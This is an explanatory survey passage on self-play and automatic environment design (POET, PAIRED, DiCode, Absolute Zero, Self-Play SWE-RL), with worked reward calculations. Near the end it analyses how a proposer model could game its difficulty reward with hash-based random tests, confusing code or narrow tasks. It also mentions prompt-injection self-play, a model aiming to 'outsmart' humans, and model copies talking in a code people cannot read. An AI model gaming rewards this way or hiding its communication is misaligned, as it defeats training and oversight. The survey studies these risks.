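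The researchers first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, these specialists beat or tied 96.3% of the human warriors, but each one alone beat or tied only 27.9% on average. The researchers then ran a form of self-play in which every new warrior had to do well against its predecessors. They repeated this from 96 different starting warriors and tested the results against 317 human warriors not used in the evolution.

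Over successive rounds, the warriors beat or tied a growing share of this outside group, with one reaching 84.5%. Warriors from different runs also became more alike in behavior but not in code, which suggests that they were approaching different implementations of a similar all-round strategy.

Kumar and colleagues also counted cycles of three warriors. Runs that kept up to ten earlier warriors as opponents had 77% fewer cycles than runs that kept only the latest. This agrees with the rock, paper, scissors example, but some cycles remained. The test on human warriors measures an average, so it can't rule out a weakness like KataGo's. Looking for one would require training new warriors against the finished champions.

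*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) applies self-play to security. Over eight generations, language models wrote programs to attack or defend a simulated car and a walking robot. The advantage shifted between attackers and defenders, and some of the defenders' failures persisted throughout. Each machine had only one run, so it is hard to tell how typical these results are.

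*GPT-Red* (2026) pits language models against each other in prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. The attacking model's success rate rose whenever it found a new method and fell once the defending model learned to resist it, so neither side's training score rose steadily. On tests not used in training, however, the defending model's resistance rose almost continuously.

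## POET and PAIRED, which generate environments along with agents

The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET, changes an agent's environment during training, whereas self-play changes only the opponents. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, used it to train simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses that the program designed during training. They argued that practice against other learners at a fixed task such as Go will never produce a machine that writes poetry or invents mathematics, so the environment has to change too.

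### How POET works

A small neural network controls the motors in the walker's hips and knees. Its inputs are rangefinder readings of the ground ahead and the positions and speeds of the walker's parts. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or using the motors heavily, and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230.

POET describes a course by a short list of numbers: the ranges of stump heights and gap widths, the height and number of stairs, and the roughness of the ground. It keeps a list of pairs, each with one course and one walker. The first pair is flat ground and a walker with random weights. POET then repeats these steps, some of them only at intervals:

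1. It trains every walker on its own course, by trying small random changes to the network's weights and shifting the weights toward the changes that scored best.
2. It copies courses whose walkers score at least 200 and alters the copies at random, for example by making the gaps wider.
3. It tries a copy of the old course's walker on each new course. If the walker scores below 50, the course is too hard, and if it scores above 300, the course is too easy. POET rejects both kinds and gives priority to the remaining courses that differ most from earlier ones.
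4. It adds the new pairs to the list and drops the oldest when the list is full. In the main experiments the limit was 20 pairs.
5. It tests the walkers on each other's courses. If a visiting walker beats the course's own walker, either immediately or after one step of training, a copy of the visitor replaces it. This is called *transfer*.

An earlier method, which evolved mazes together with programs that solve them, rejected any maze that no current program could finish. POET accepts a course that no walker can finish yet, as long as one gets far enough to learn from training on it.

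Transfer can also help on easier courses. In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle without fully standing up. POET copied the course and added small stumps, where the crouching walker kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. After 1,175 iterations, POET transferred the upright walker back to flat ground, where further training raised its score to 349. The original walker had reached 309 after the same amount of training, and 3,000 further iterations without transfer barely changed how it walked.

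### Training directly on the courses POET had solved

To test whether the detours were necessary, Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from scratch on five courses that POET had solved, using the same training method and running it five times per course. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the 230 needed to solve a course. The walkers typically moved forward and then froze in front of an obstacle, because there is a 100-point penalty for falling and none for standing still.

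A second control used a hand-ordered curriculum that began on flat ground and made the obstacles harder in small random steps toward one of POET's courses, moving on whenever the walker scored 200. The researchers graded the target courses by how many of three conditions they met: stumps of at least 2.4 units, gaps of at least 6 and roughness of at least 4.5. Walkers trained on the curriculum often solved courses that met one condition, but they fell well short on courses that met two or three.

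The researchers also ran POET three times with transfer turned off. It still produced and solved courses that met one or two of the three conditions, but none that met all of them.

These results show that a training method can fail on a hard task when it starts with that task or approaches it along one particular path, but succeed by training on other tasks first. This seems to happen because a walker that can already clear small obstacles gains points by attempting larger ones, while an untrained walker mostly loses points. The curriculum control also started with small obstacles, so gradual difficulty alone does not explain POET's success.

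But the researchers compared the methods on courses that POET had generated and solved, not on courses chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a particular target. The curriculum control received as many training steps as POET had spent on the target course and its ancestors, excluding the steps spent on the other walkers POET was training. More steps might not have helped walkers that had stopped improving, but a better-designed curriculum might have.

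### Levels that nobody can solve

Most of the courses POET can generate are passable, but in many games a random change can make a level impossible, for example by walling off the exit. *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (Dharna, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) studied a version of POET for a dungeon game where the player must carry a key to a door while monsters chase them. Its filter rejects a level as too easy if a player making random moves can win it, and as too hard if a program that searches ahead can't win it.

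Without the filter, the levels became much more alike. The share of one-door levels solved fell to 61%, from 83% and 90% in two runs with the filter. The share of levels with several doors solved fell from 29% to 10%. Some of the unfiltered levels may have had no solution, so worse learning may not explain the whole drop.

Dharna and colleagues also sorted the levels into kinds after training. Most transfers were between levels of the same kind, but in the runs with a filter, 39% to 75% of the solved levels had involved a transfer from a different kind. This supports the idea that unrelated tasks can be useful steps, although it doesn't show that every such transfer was necessary.

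### What Enhanced POET changed

POET originally measured how new a course was using the list of numbers that described it, so the measure worked only for those kinds of obstacles. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced it with a measure based on how the walkers perform. The program runs all current and past walkers on a course and clips very low and very high scores, so that differences among complete failures, or among easy successes, don't count. It then ranks the walkers and rescales the ranks to run from −0.5 to 0.5.

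Suppose three walkers have ranks of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on a flat course. A course with high stumps might reverse the order, because a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground but clears stumps easily. The distance between the two courses is then √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. If a course with rougher ground leaves the order unchanged, its distance from the flat course is 0, even if the two look very different. The novelty of a course is its average distance to the five nearest courses, past or present.

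On the original obstacles, producing courses of the same variety and difficulty took 82% more training steps with this measure than with the hand-designed one. But the new measure works for any environment in which agents receive scores, so the researchers could switch to encoding courses with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The first networks are simple and produce flat or sloping ground. Mutations add nodes and connections, which makes the landscapes more intricate, and in principle a large enough network can produce any landscape.

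Enhanced POET also made transfer stricter. A visiting walker must beat the best of the resident's last five scores, both before and after a step of training. The share of successful replacements fell from about 50% to 22%, yet POET solved courses of the same difficulty with a fifth less computation. Many of the original transfers were probably due to lucky scores.

The researchers then repeated the controls on 15 courses from five runs, using both the original training method and another standard one. Direct training solved some early courses, as did a curriculum that started on flat ground and gradually raised the landscape. Both did much worse than POET on courses from the middle and end of the runs.

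Wang and colleagues measured progress by counting the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers so far and that POET eventually solved. The original POET's count leveled off after about 20,000 iterations, as it ran out of new combinations of obstacles. Enhanced POET's count was still rising at 60,000 iterations, though it rose slightly more slowly after 30,000 because harder courses took longer to learn.

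This count depends on POET's own walkers, so it is not an external measure. The walkers were specialists that did poorly on many courses other than their own, including earlier ones. A walker that could cross almost any terrain would make most new courses too easy to be counted, so the count could rise more slowly even though the walker was better.

### Why PAIRED rewards regret

POET relies on score limits that people choose, and it discards many of the courses it generates. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) instead trained a neural network to design environments. They called the general problem *unsupervised environment design*. People supply an environment with free settings, such as wall positions, and a program chooses settings that suit the learner.

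The obvious way to train a designer is to reward it when the learner does badly, but then it learns to build mazes with no way to the goal. Dennis and colleagues instead reward it for *regret*, the gap between the score an agent gets on a task and the best score attainable on it. Since nobody knows the best attainable score on a newly invented maze, their method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. The *adversary* builds a maze, the *protagonist* is the agent that the researchers want to train, and the *antagonist* is the second agent. After each has made several attempts,

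regret ≈ antagonist's best score − protagonist's average score.

The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this number, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

Suppose an agent scores 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / 100) if it reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The protagonist makes ten attempts at each of four mazes. It always reaches the goal in the open room, but succeeds only twice in the maze with one corner and once in the winding maze. The antagonist finds the shortest path wherever there is one.

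| Maze | Shortest path | Antagonist's best | Protagonist's average | Reward for plain difficulty | Reward for regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 10 steps | 0.91 | 0.91 | −0.91 | 0 |
| One corner | 20 steps | 0.82 | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.66 |
| Winding | 60 steps | 0.46 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.41 |
| Goal walled off | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary rewarded only for difficulty, measured as the negative of the protagonist's average score, does best by walling off the goal. The protagonist can't improve its score in that maze, so training stops. An adversary rewarded for regret gets zero for the walled-off maze, because the antagonist fails there too. Regret is highest in the maze with one corner, which is the easiest maze that the protagonist usually fails. Once the protagonist masters it, regret there drops to zero and the adversary does better with the winding maze. The mazes therefore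 get harder without anyone setting a schedule.

The regret estimate can be wrong when scores depend on luck. If the task is to guess a coin flip for a score of 1 or 0, no agent can expect to average more than 0.5, so a protagonist that averages 0.5 has no true regret. But over several attempts the antagonist's best score is almost always 1, so the estimate is about 0.5. The estimate can also miss hard but solvable mazes, because a maze that both agents fail gets the same estimate as an impossible one.

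### The minimax-regret guarantee

A *minimax-regret* policy makes its largest regret across all environments as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues compare minimax regret with two other rules for choosing a policy. One is maximin, which the 2005 proof about self-play used, and which picks the policy with the highest worst-case score. Suppose policy A scores 0 in each of two environments, while policy B scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. Maximin picks A because its worst score is 0, compared with −1 for B. Minimax regret picks B because its largest regret is only 1, compared with 100 for A.

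Training on random environments favors the policy with the highest average score. Suppose there are five environments and success means scoring at least 75. One policy scores 75 in every environment, while five others each score 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth, with each failing in a different environment. Only the first policy always succeeds, but the others have a higher average, 80. Minimax regret selects the first policy because its largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for the others.

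They prove a general version of this. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the range of scores among successes or among failures, then every minimax-regret policy also succeeds wherever success is possible.

Another theorem concerns PAIRED itself. It states that the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy if two conditions hold:

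- The three players are in a Nash equilibrium, so none of them can gain by changing alone.
- The adversary and the antagonist cannot gain by changing together.

Under the second condition, the two can be treated as a single player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies.

The second condition matters because introducing hard mazes requires the adversary and the antagonist to change together. Suppose neither agent can solve winding mazes, and the adversary never builds them. If it built one, both agents would fail and regret would be zero. If the antagonist learned to solve them, it would gain nothing, because it never meets any. Neither player gains by changing alone, so the three can be in equilibrium while the protagonist still fails every winding maze. Without the second condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at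 least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which guarantees little if the antagonist is weak.

Neither theorem shows that training reaches such an equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues note that learning with several agents may not converge.

### Results on mazes designed by people

In the main experiment, the adversary placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks on a 13-by-13 grid. The agents saw only a five-by-five patch of the grid. The researchers then tested the protagonists on new mazes without further training, with ten attempts for each of five training runs.

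| Training method | Solved the Labyrinth | Solved the Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random mazes | 0% | 0% |
| Adversary rewarded for plain difficulty | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

People designed both test mazes, and the adversary never saw them, so they are an external measure, though the researchers tuned their settings on other, similar mazes. PAIRED's agents still failed more than half the time. On simpler tests, such as four connected rooms, the gap between the methods was smaller.

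PAIRED also trained a simulated one-legged robot while an adversary applied forces to its joints. Once the researchers removed the limits on the adversary's strength, an adversary rewarded only for making the task difficult drove the robot's score to zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible, and the robot trained against it coped better with changes in mass and friction.

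The researchers tried to strengthen the antagonist by giving the role to whichever agent in a group was currently best. This prevented the adversary and a fixed antagonist from adapting to each other, and the results were worse. That fits the theorem's second condition, but there may be other explanations.

Dennis and colleagues describe POET as a population of adversaries rewarded simply for difficulty, and in their comparison such a population did about as well as random mazes. Dharna and colleagues dispute that description because POET's filter only requires a course to be suitable, not as hard as possible. The stand-in for POET lacked this filter, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether POET or PAIRED is better.

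### Whether the invention is unbounded

The abstract of the first POET paper suggests that algorithms like it could create new and increasingly complex capabilities "without bound". In all three systems, however, people fixed the simulator, how environments are encoded, and how agents are scored in them.

| | POET | Enhanced POET | PAIRED's mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Two-dimensional physics and one walker body | Same | Grid with a fixed set of moves |
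| Encoding | Stumps, gaps, stairs and roughness, up to set maximums | Ground profile drawn by a network that can grow | Start, goal and up to 50 walls |
| Score | Forward movement, with penalties | Same | Reaching the goal quickly |

The original POET can generate only a limited range of courses, and its count of new ones leveled off as expected. PAIRED's encoding allows fewer than 10⁴⁸ mazes, which is still far too many to try them all, but every maze involves walking to a goal on the same small grid.

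Enhanced POET has no such limit on its landscapes, but its walker can still cross only some of them. Wang and colleagues expect the count to flatten eventually because the walker will run out of new terrain it can physically cross. They attribute this to the obstacle courses and call the algorithm itself "arguably unbounded". Their experiments can't settle whether it is, because a count that is still rising after 60,000 iterations may just not have reached its limit yet. Even if new environments never ran out, they might be trivial, like counting to ever larger numbers.

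Another limit is that POET judges its walkers by the same criterion on every new task, so it does not choose its own goals in the sense used for PowerPlay. In 2019, Wang and colleagues wrote that truly open-ended learning would ultimately require the reward function to change too, and left this for future work.

These fixed parts also strongly affect what the agents learn. Dennis and colleagues tried another encoding, in which the adversary chose what to put in each square of the grid, one square at a time. The average length of the paths that agents could solve fell from about 15 steps to about two, probably because an untrained adversary using this encoding mostly builds impossible mazes. In the dungeon game, the standard score gives a point for each monster killed, and agents trained on it learned to hunt monsters instead of winning. With one door, they solved 62% of levels, compared with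 83% and 90% when the score rewarded reaching the goal quickly.

### Later methods for choosing environments

A later method, ACCEL, combines POET's mutations with PAIRED's regret. It makes small edits to environments in which the agent's estimated regret is high, instead of training an adversary. *Towards Agent-based Test Support Systems* (2025) explains that this approach assumes a small edit changes regret only a little.

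Regret is still hard to estimate because the best policy is unknown in complex environments, as *TRACED* (2025) notes. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as how far results exceed the agent's own predictions. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels. Their new estimate did better, and combining it with a generator that receives more frequent feedback helped most in large environments. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) extends environment design to pairs of a task and a level, so the program varies what the agent has to do as well as where.

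Other researchers have language models write the environments. In Eurekaverse, described in the robot-learning survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a language model proposes increasingly hard obstacle courses in simulation, and the parkour skills carry over to a real robot. In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), a coding agent builds three-dimensional scenes and improves alongside the agent that trains in them. *TRACE* (2026) gives a language model a description of a learner's mistakes and asks for an environment that teaches the missing skill. Every environment has to fit the same programming interface, so here too people fix part of the encoding.

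### DiCode, a language model that writes practice worlds

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) tested this idea in Craftax, a game in which an agent must gather resources, make tools and fight its way down through a dungeon. The paper's system, DiCode, gives a language model the description of an earlier practice level and the agent's recent success rates. The model then describes a new level and writes its Python code, which can change the starting equipment, the rules of combat and the goal. One early level placed the agent near finished workstations and extra resources so that it could learn to make iron armor, and a later version removed this help.

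DiCode favors levels with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This value is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time, and 0 when it always fails or always succeeds. Like regret, it is zero for impossible levels, but calculating it doesn't require a second agent. The average success rate on the practice levels stayed near 50%, so the researchers measured progress on 1,024 Craftax worlds that the agent had not trained on.

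| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| DiCode | 48.55 |
| DiCode, building on earlier levels picked at random | 46.44 |
| DiCode with a medium-sized language model | 45.88 |
| DiCode with a small language model | 44.38 |
| DiCode, with the language model setting only the goals | 42.82 |
| Ordinary training on Craftax | 41.59 |
| DiCode, with no information about the agent | 41.12 |

Mitsides and colleagues found that DiCode scored 17% higher than ordinary training, the strongest of the methods they compared it with. Its agents made iron armor in 47% of games, compared with at most 15% for the other methods. They also defeated gnome warriors in 15% of games and gnome archers in 11%, while agents trained with the other methods never defeated either.

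The older environment-design methods in this comparison could choose only among terrain layouts, while DiCode could also change equipment and rules. Most of DiCode's advantage disappeared when its language model could set only goals, so the comparison partly measures the effect of this extra freedom. All the methods had the same budget of two billion game steps, but that budget excludes the language model's computation.

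The last row of the table shows that levels the language model wrote without information about the agent gave no improvement over ordinary training. The model's knowledge of the game was therefore not enough, and it also had to adapt the levels to the agent.

Like the agent that practices guessing coin flips, DiCode can keep favoring levels that its own agent wins half the time by luck. Mitsides and colleagues suggest also taking learning progress into account. They note that because the game engine is fixed, the language model can rearrange the world and adjust existing rules but can't yet create entirely new mechanics.

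## Absolute Zero, a language model that sets itself coding tasks

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model both to write tasks and to solve them, whereas DiCode's language model writes practice levels for a separate agent, inside a game engine that people built. Absolute Zero's tasks are puzzles about short Python programs, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. Python can express any computation, so the range of possible tasks is far wider than in a game like Craftax.

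When the Absolute Zero Reasoner came out in May 2025, developers usually taught language models to reason by giving them thousands of problems with known answers and rewarding correct responses. Zhao and colleagues wanted to train a model without collected problems. They expected good problems to run short, and they thought human-written problems might teach little to a system that had surpassed people.

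### Three kinds of puzzle

Each puzzle is made from a program, an input and the output the program returns for it. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds 1 returns 11 for the input 5. The solver sees part of this information and has to supply the rest.

| Task type | What the solver sees | What it must supply | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input 5 | The output | 11 |
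| Abduction | The program and the output 11 | An input | Any input for which the program returns 11 |
| Induction | Five input-output pairs and a short description | A program | A program that also gives the right outputs for five hidden inputs |

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and the interpreter works out the output, so the model can set a puzzle without knowing the answer. For induction, the proposer receives a program from an earlier puzzle and writes ten inputs and a description. Some of the resulting input-output pairs are hidden from the solver, and a solver that just lists the answers it has seen, like the lookup table that PowerPlay could build, will fail on them.

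Each round of training has four steps:

1. The proposer sees a few of its earlier puzzles (six for deduction and abduction) and writes a different one.
2. The interpreter runs the program. It rejects the puzzle if the program crashes, uses a banned module (such as those for random numbers and dates) or gives different outputs in two runs.
3. The solver attempts the puzzles that passed, and the interpreter marks its answers. Eight attempts at a puzzle give an estimate of how hard it is.
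4. The rewards for proposing and for solving update the same set of weights.

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the check in step 2 matters. Pu and colleagues built a similar loop around a smaller model that, before training, correctly predicted the output of 14% of test programs. Accuracy rose to between 67% and 71% with the check but fell below 1% without it, even when the solver's reward still depended on the interpreter's output. The proposer had started to write programs whose output varied from run to run, for example because Python does not always list the members of a set in the same order, so whether an answer was marked correct depended partly on chance. When the team repeated the experiment in a tiny language that cannot produce ambiguous outputs, solvers marked by the interpreter no longer collapsed without the check, though they did not improve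 either.

### The solve rate that the reward favors

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate s, which is the share of the eight attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

In theory, this formula gives the highest reward to the hardest solvable tasks, since a solve rate of one in a thousand would earn 0.999. But all eight of the system's attempts at such a task will almost always fail and earn a reward of zero.

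To find the best difficulty, let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If the reward were always 1 − s, its average would be 1 − p. The exception for s = 1 makes no difference, because 1 − s is already 0 there. The exception for s = 0 takes away a reward of 1, and this happens with probability (1 − p)⁸. Therefore

expected reward = (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

The slope of this curve is −1 + 8(1 − p)⁷. It is zero when 1 − p = 8^(−1/7), or about 0.743, so the reward peaks at p ≈ 0.26.

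| Chance of solving the task in one attempt | Expected reward for the proposer |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

With n attempts per puzzle, the expected reward peaks at a solve rate of 1 − n^(−1/(n − 1)), which is 50% for two attempts, 37% for four and 17% for 16. The most rewarded difficulty therefore depends on how many attempts the researchers have the compute to run, as well as on the formula. With more than two attempts, the reward is highest for puzzles that the solver usually gets wrong, unlike DiCode's p(1 − p), which is highest for levels that the agent wins half the time.

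### Gains on outside tests

Zhao and colleagues trained several sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models and one of Meta's Llama models. They tested the models on three sets of coding problems and six sets of mathematics problems, none of which they used in training. The table gives the average percentage solved before and after this training. "7B" means seven billion weights, and "Coder" models had extra pretraining on code.

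| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |

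The two 7B models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, although they practiced only on puzzles about code. Models that other researchers trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics. Since the models have no influence over these tests, the gains can't come from choosing easier tasks.

The 7B Coder model's overall score of 50.4 beat the previous best for a comparable model, 48.6, which came from training on 57,000 human-curated problems. But that earlier model started from the ordinary Qwen 7B. Absolute Zero reached 46.8 from the same starting point, slightly worse than training on the human-curated problems. Some of the individual scores are also noisy, because two of the mathematics tests have only 30 questions each. The 7B Coder model's rise from 6.7% to 20% on one of them amounts to four more correct answers.

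### What "zero data" means

The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers to training tasks. AlphaZero started from random weights, but every model in the table had been trained on a huge amount of human text and code before it wrote its first puzzle. This earlier training appears to affect how much a model gains. The 7B Coder model started behind the ordinary 7B model in mathematics and finished ahead of it. Larger models gained more than smaller ones, and the weaker Llama model gained least.

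People also chose the three task types and wrote the instructions, which ask the proposer for puzzles that require deep algorithmic reasoning. The only example program they supplied returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it. When they started the model with programs from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, coding scores started higher but leveled off at about the same point, and mathematics scores were lower.

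*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) uses the phrase "zero data" for pretraining itself, with experiments on models as small as a million weights. The choice of tasks had a large effect in these experiments, since reversing the sign of the task generator's reward left the model worse than one with random weights.

### How much the proposer's training contributes

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, using the ordinary 7B model, which scored 39.8 before training.

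| Version | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 46.8 |
| Rewards for solving only | 45.4 |
| Proposer sees no earlier puzzles | 43.8 |
| No induction tasks | 43.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 43.3 |

Variety among the tasks mattered more than the proposer's reward. Without any reward for proposing tasks, the model still improved by 5.6 points, compared with 7.0 with the reward. The tasks kept changing even without that reward, because the proposer and the solver share weights.

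*CompassPlay* (2026) repeated this comparison on the 7B Coder model with different benchmarks, using three runs for the difficulty reward and one for training only the solver. With the difficulty reward, the model scored 56.9% on coding and 47.7% on mathematics, compared with 55.0% and 48.0% when only the solver was trained. The reward therefore seems to add little, possibly because it gives equal value to all tasks with the same solve rate. The solver can fail a sorting puzzle and a puzzle about obscure text formatting equally often, say three times in four, even though they exercise different skills.

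The paper's alternative reward uses 32 solved mathematics problems from outside the loop. The proposer's reward is higher when training on its task would adjust the solver's weights in a direction closer to the one that training on the 32 problems would produce. This raised the averages to 58.4% on coding and 50.4% on mathematics, though the mathematics scores varied considerably between runs. With this reward, people decide what the tasks should be useful for, although the proposer still invents them.

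Zhao and colleagues also describe changes that didn't help. They tried to make programs harder by requiring each new one to build on earlier ones, but the model often wrote a program that called an old one and returned its answer unchanged. Extra rewards for complex or diverse programs made no clear difference. Comments in the programs sometimes gave away what the code did, but removing them made performance worse, possibly because some puzzles couldn't be solved without those hints. While designing a puzzle, the Llama model wrote that its aim was to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need human oversight.

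The supply of useful tasks can also run out, even when the proposer has a whole programming language available. In one of the stable runs by Pu and colleagues, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps while new puzzles came in, then more slowly as it reused old ones, and stopped improving after about 440 steps. In another, fewer than 1% of the late proposals qualified for training, mainly because so few were at the right difficulty for the solver. These runs used a model with four billion weights, so a larger one might last longer.

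Such problems are hard to detect from the rewards. In Absolute Zero, one role's reward tended to fall when the other's rose. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reproduced this pattern and found that a reward can improve steadily even when the tasks are degenerate.

### Planting and repairing bugs in real software

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, which first appeared in December 2025, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) criticize Absolute Zero for limiting the model to a Python interpreter. A person limited in this way, they argue, might learn every detail of Python, but not what programmers know from working on large projects. Their own system gives the model real software projects to work on. A single language model with 32 billion weights plants bugs in the code as proposer and repairs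 them as solver.

The proposer receives a project with its supporting software installed but no instructions for testing it, so it has to find the tests and work out how to run them. It then submits one change that breaks the code and a second that removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. The solver sees the broken code and the reverse of the second change, which shows what the repaired code must do. The system deletes the project's version history so that the solver cannot look up the original code. It also restores the original test files before marking the repair.

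Before the solver sees a bug, automatic checks confirm that the tests passed on the original code, that enough of them fail on the broken code, and that weakening the tests hides some of the failures. Another check restores each changed file on its own and rejects the submission if this doesn't fix at least one failing test, since that file had nothing to do with the bug. When the solver fails to repair a bug, its faulty repair can become a new bug, which resembles the mistakes programmers make.

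The solver earns 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The proposer's reward is

- −1 if the bug fails the checks,
- −0.8 if the solve rate s is 0 or 1,
- 1 − 1.8s if s is in between.

For valid bugs and eight attempts, the same steps as before give an expected reward of −0.8 + 1.8 × [(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸]. This is the Absolute Zero curve, stretched and shifted down, so it again peaks at p ≈ 0.26. Wei and colleagues place the peak at around 0.2.

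### Results on real software issues

Wei and colleagues tested the model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems that users had reported in software projects, and on 731 harder problems from SWE-Bench Pro. Self-play raised the score by 10.4 points on the first and 7.8 on the second. The standard error on SWE-bench Verified is about two points, so the 10.4-point gain is well beyond noise. Throughout training, the self-play model also scored higher than a version that learned from human-written problem descriptions and tests in the same projects. The benchmark problems are written in ordinary English, which the self-play training never used to describe a bug.

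In another comparison, a model trained only to repair a fixed set of bugs saved from earlier self-play did worse than one that kept planting new bugs. The changing tasks may explain this, but the self-play model also practiced planting bugs, which requires finding out how a project works. Training only on planting bugs, however, made the model worse at repairing them.

As in Absolute Zero, the difficulty part of the reward had almost no effect. A proposer that earned 1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one did nearly as well. Wei and colleagues suggest that a single noisy solve rate gives the proposer too little information about what made a bug hard. The instructions had a clearer effect. When asked only for bugs, the model mostly made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Asking it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and combining this with undoing old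 changes from the project's history worked best.

### How a proposer could stop the solver from learning

A weak difficulty reward may be safer than a strong one. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable proposer could earn the highest possible reward while teaching the solver nothing. It could do this by setting a task that the solver completes about a quarter of the time, whatever the solver does.

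If the proposer can write tests, it can write one that passes at random with probability 0.26. Requiring tests to give the same result every time doesn't prevent this, because a test can hash the submitted code and pass only if the hash falls in a certain range. The result is then fixed for each piece of code but unpredictable to the solver. If the original code has to pass, the test can include an exception for it. Even if people set the tests in advance, the proposer can hide the random failure in the project itself and make the surrounding code too confusing for the solver to find it, so that the solver's best response is to leave the code alone.

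A similar trick could get past Absolute Zero's checks. Suppose a program puts a number through many scrambling steps and returns the remainder after division by 4. The program is deterministic and needs no banned module. The solver has to find an input that gives the output 3. If the steps are too long to follow without running the code, any guess is right about a quarter of the time. The proposer's expected reward is then 0.75 − 0.75⁸, or about 0.65, which is almost exactly the maximum.

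The other strategy involves real skills but only a narrow range of them. Wei and colleagues call this a "tunnel-vision" proposer, and their example is long multiplication. A solver that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 135 steps without a mistake about 26% of the time. If it improves to 99.9% per step, the proposer can restore the same solve rate by setting calculations of about 1,360 steps. The solver has learned something, but only about multiplication, and at some length it will stop improving while the proposer continues to earn the maximum reward. A proposer can also chain unrelated tasks. If the solver completes each of three tasks 64% of the time, it completes all three 26% of the time.

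The learner that set itself longer and longer sums did the same, but its outside test contained only sums, so the test did not reveal how narrow its practice was.

### Why chess does not have this problem

The payoffs alone don't explain the difference from chess. When a bug's solve rate s is between 0 and 1, the solver in Self-Play SWE-RL earns 2s − 1 on average and the proposer earns 1 − 1.8s. These add up to only 0.2s, so the game is close to zero-sum. The main exception is s = 0, where both sides lose.

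How each side can make things difficult for the other matters more. A chess player can do so only by playing better moves, and the training is meant to teach players to answer better moves. The rules of chess also fix what counts as perfect play, whereas a proposer writes part of the rules for each new task. It can make a task harder by adding chance, confusing code or length, which need not teach the solver anything useful. Wei and colleagues therefore expect thorough self-play to produce superhuman chess, but they don't want a proposer and solver to explore their game thoroughly.

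Rewarding the proposer for true regret would remove its incentive to propose random tests, since their regret is zero. The proposer could still keep setting one narrow kind of task, such as longer multiplications, because a better solver could do them.

These strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues did not report a model that adopted them. They point out that even a very intelligent proposer might not find the strategies if it doesn't know how its reward works.

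### Keeping the proposer close to real tasks

Wei and colleagues suggest three remedies. The first is to base tasks on large and varied collections of real material, such as software projects or documents. The second is to keep the proposer close to the behavior its instructions initially produce, while still letting it learn to pass the validity checks and roughly judge difficulty. The third is to use self-play to improve a model's everyday language only if the model also keeps learning from current human language. Two copies of a model can communicate well in a code that no person understands, and they can settle on conduct that people reject. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a split of some money and the other can refuse it, leaving both with nothing. The optimal strategy is to accept any positive offer, but people often turn down unfair ones.

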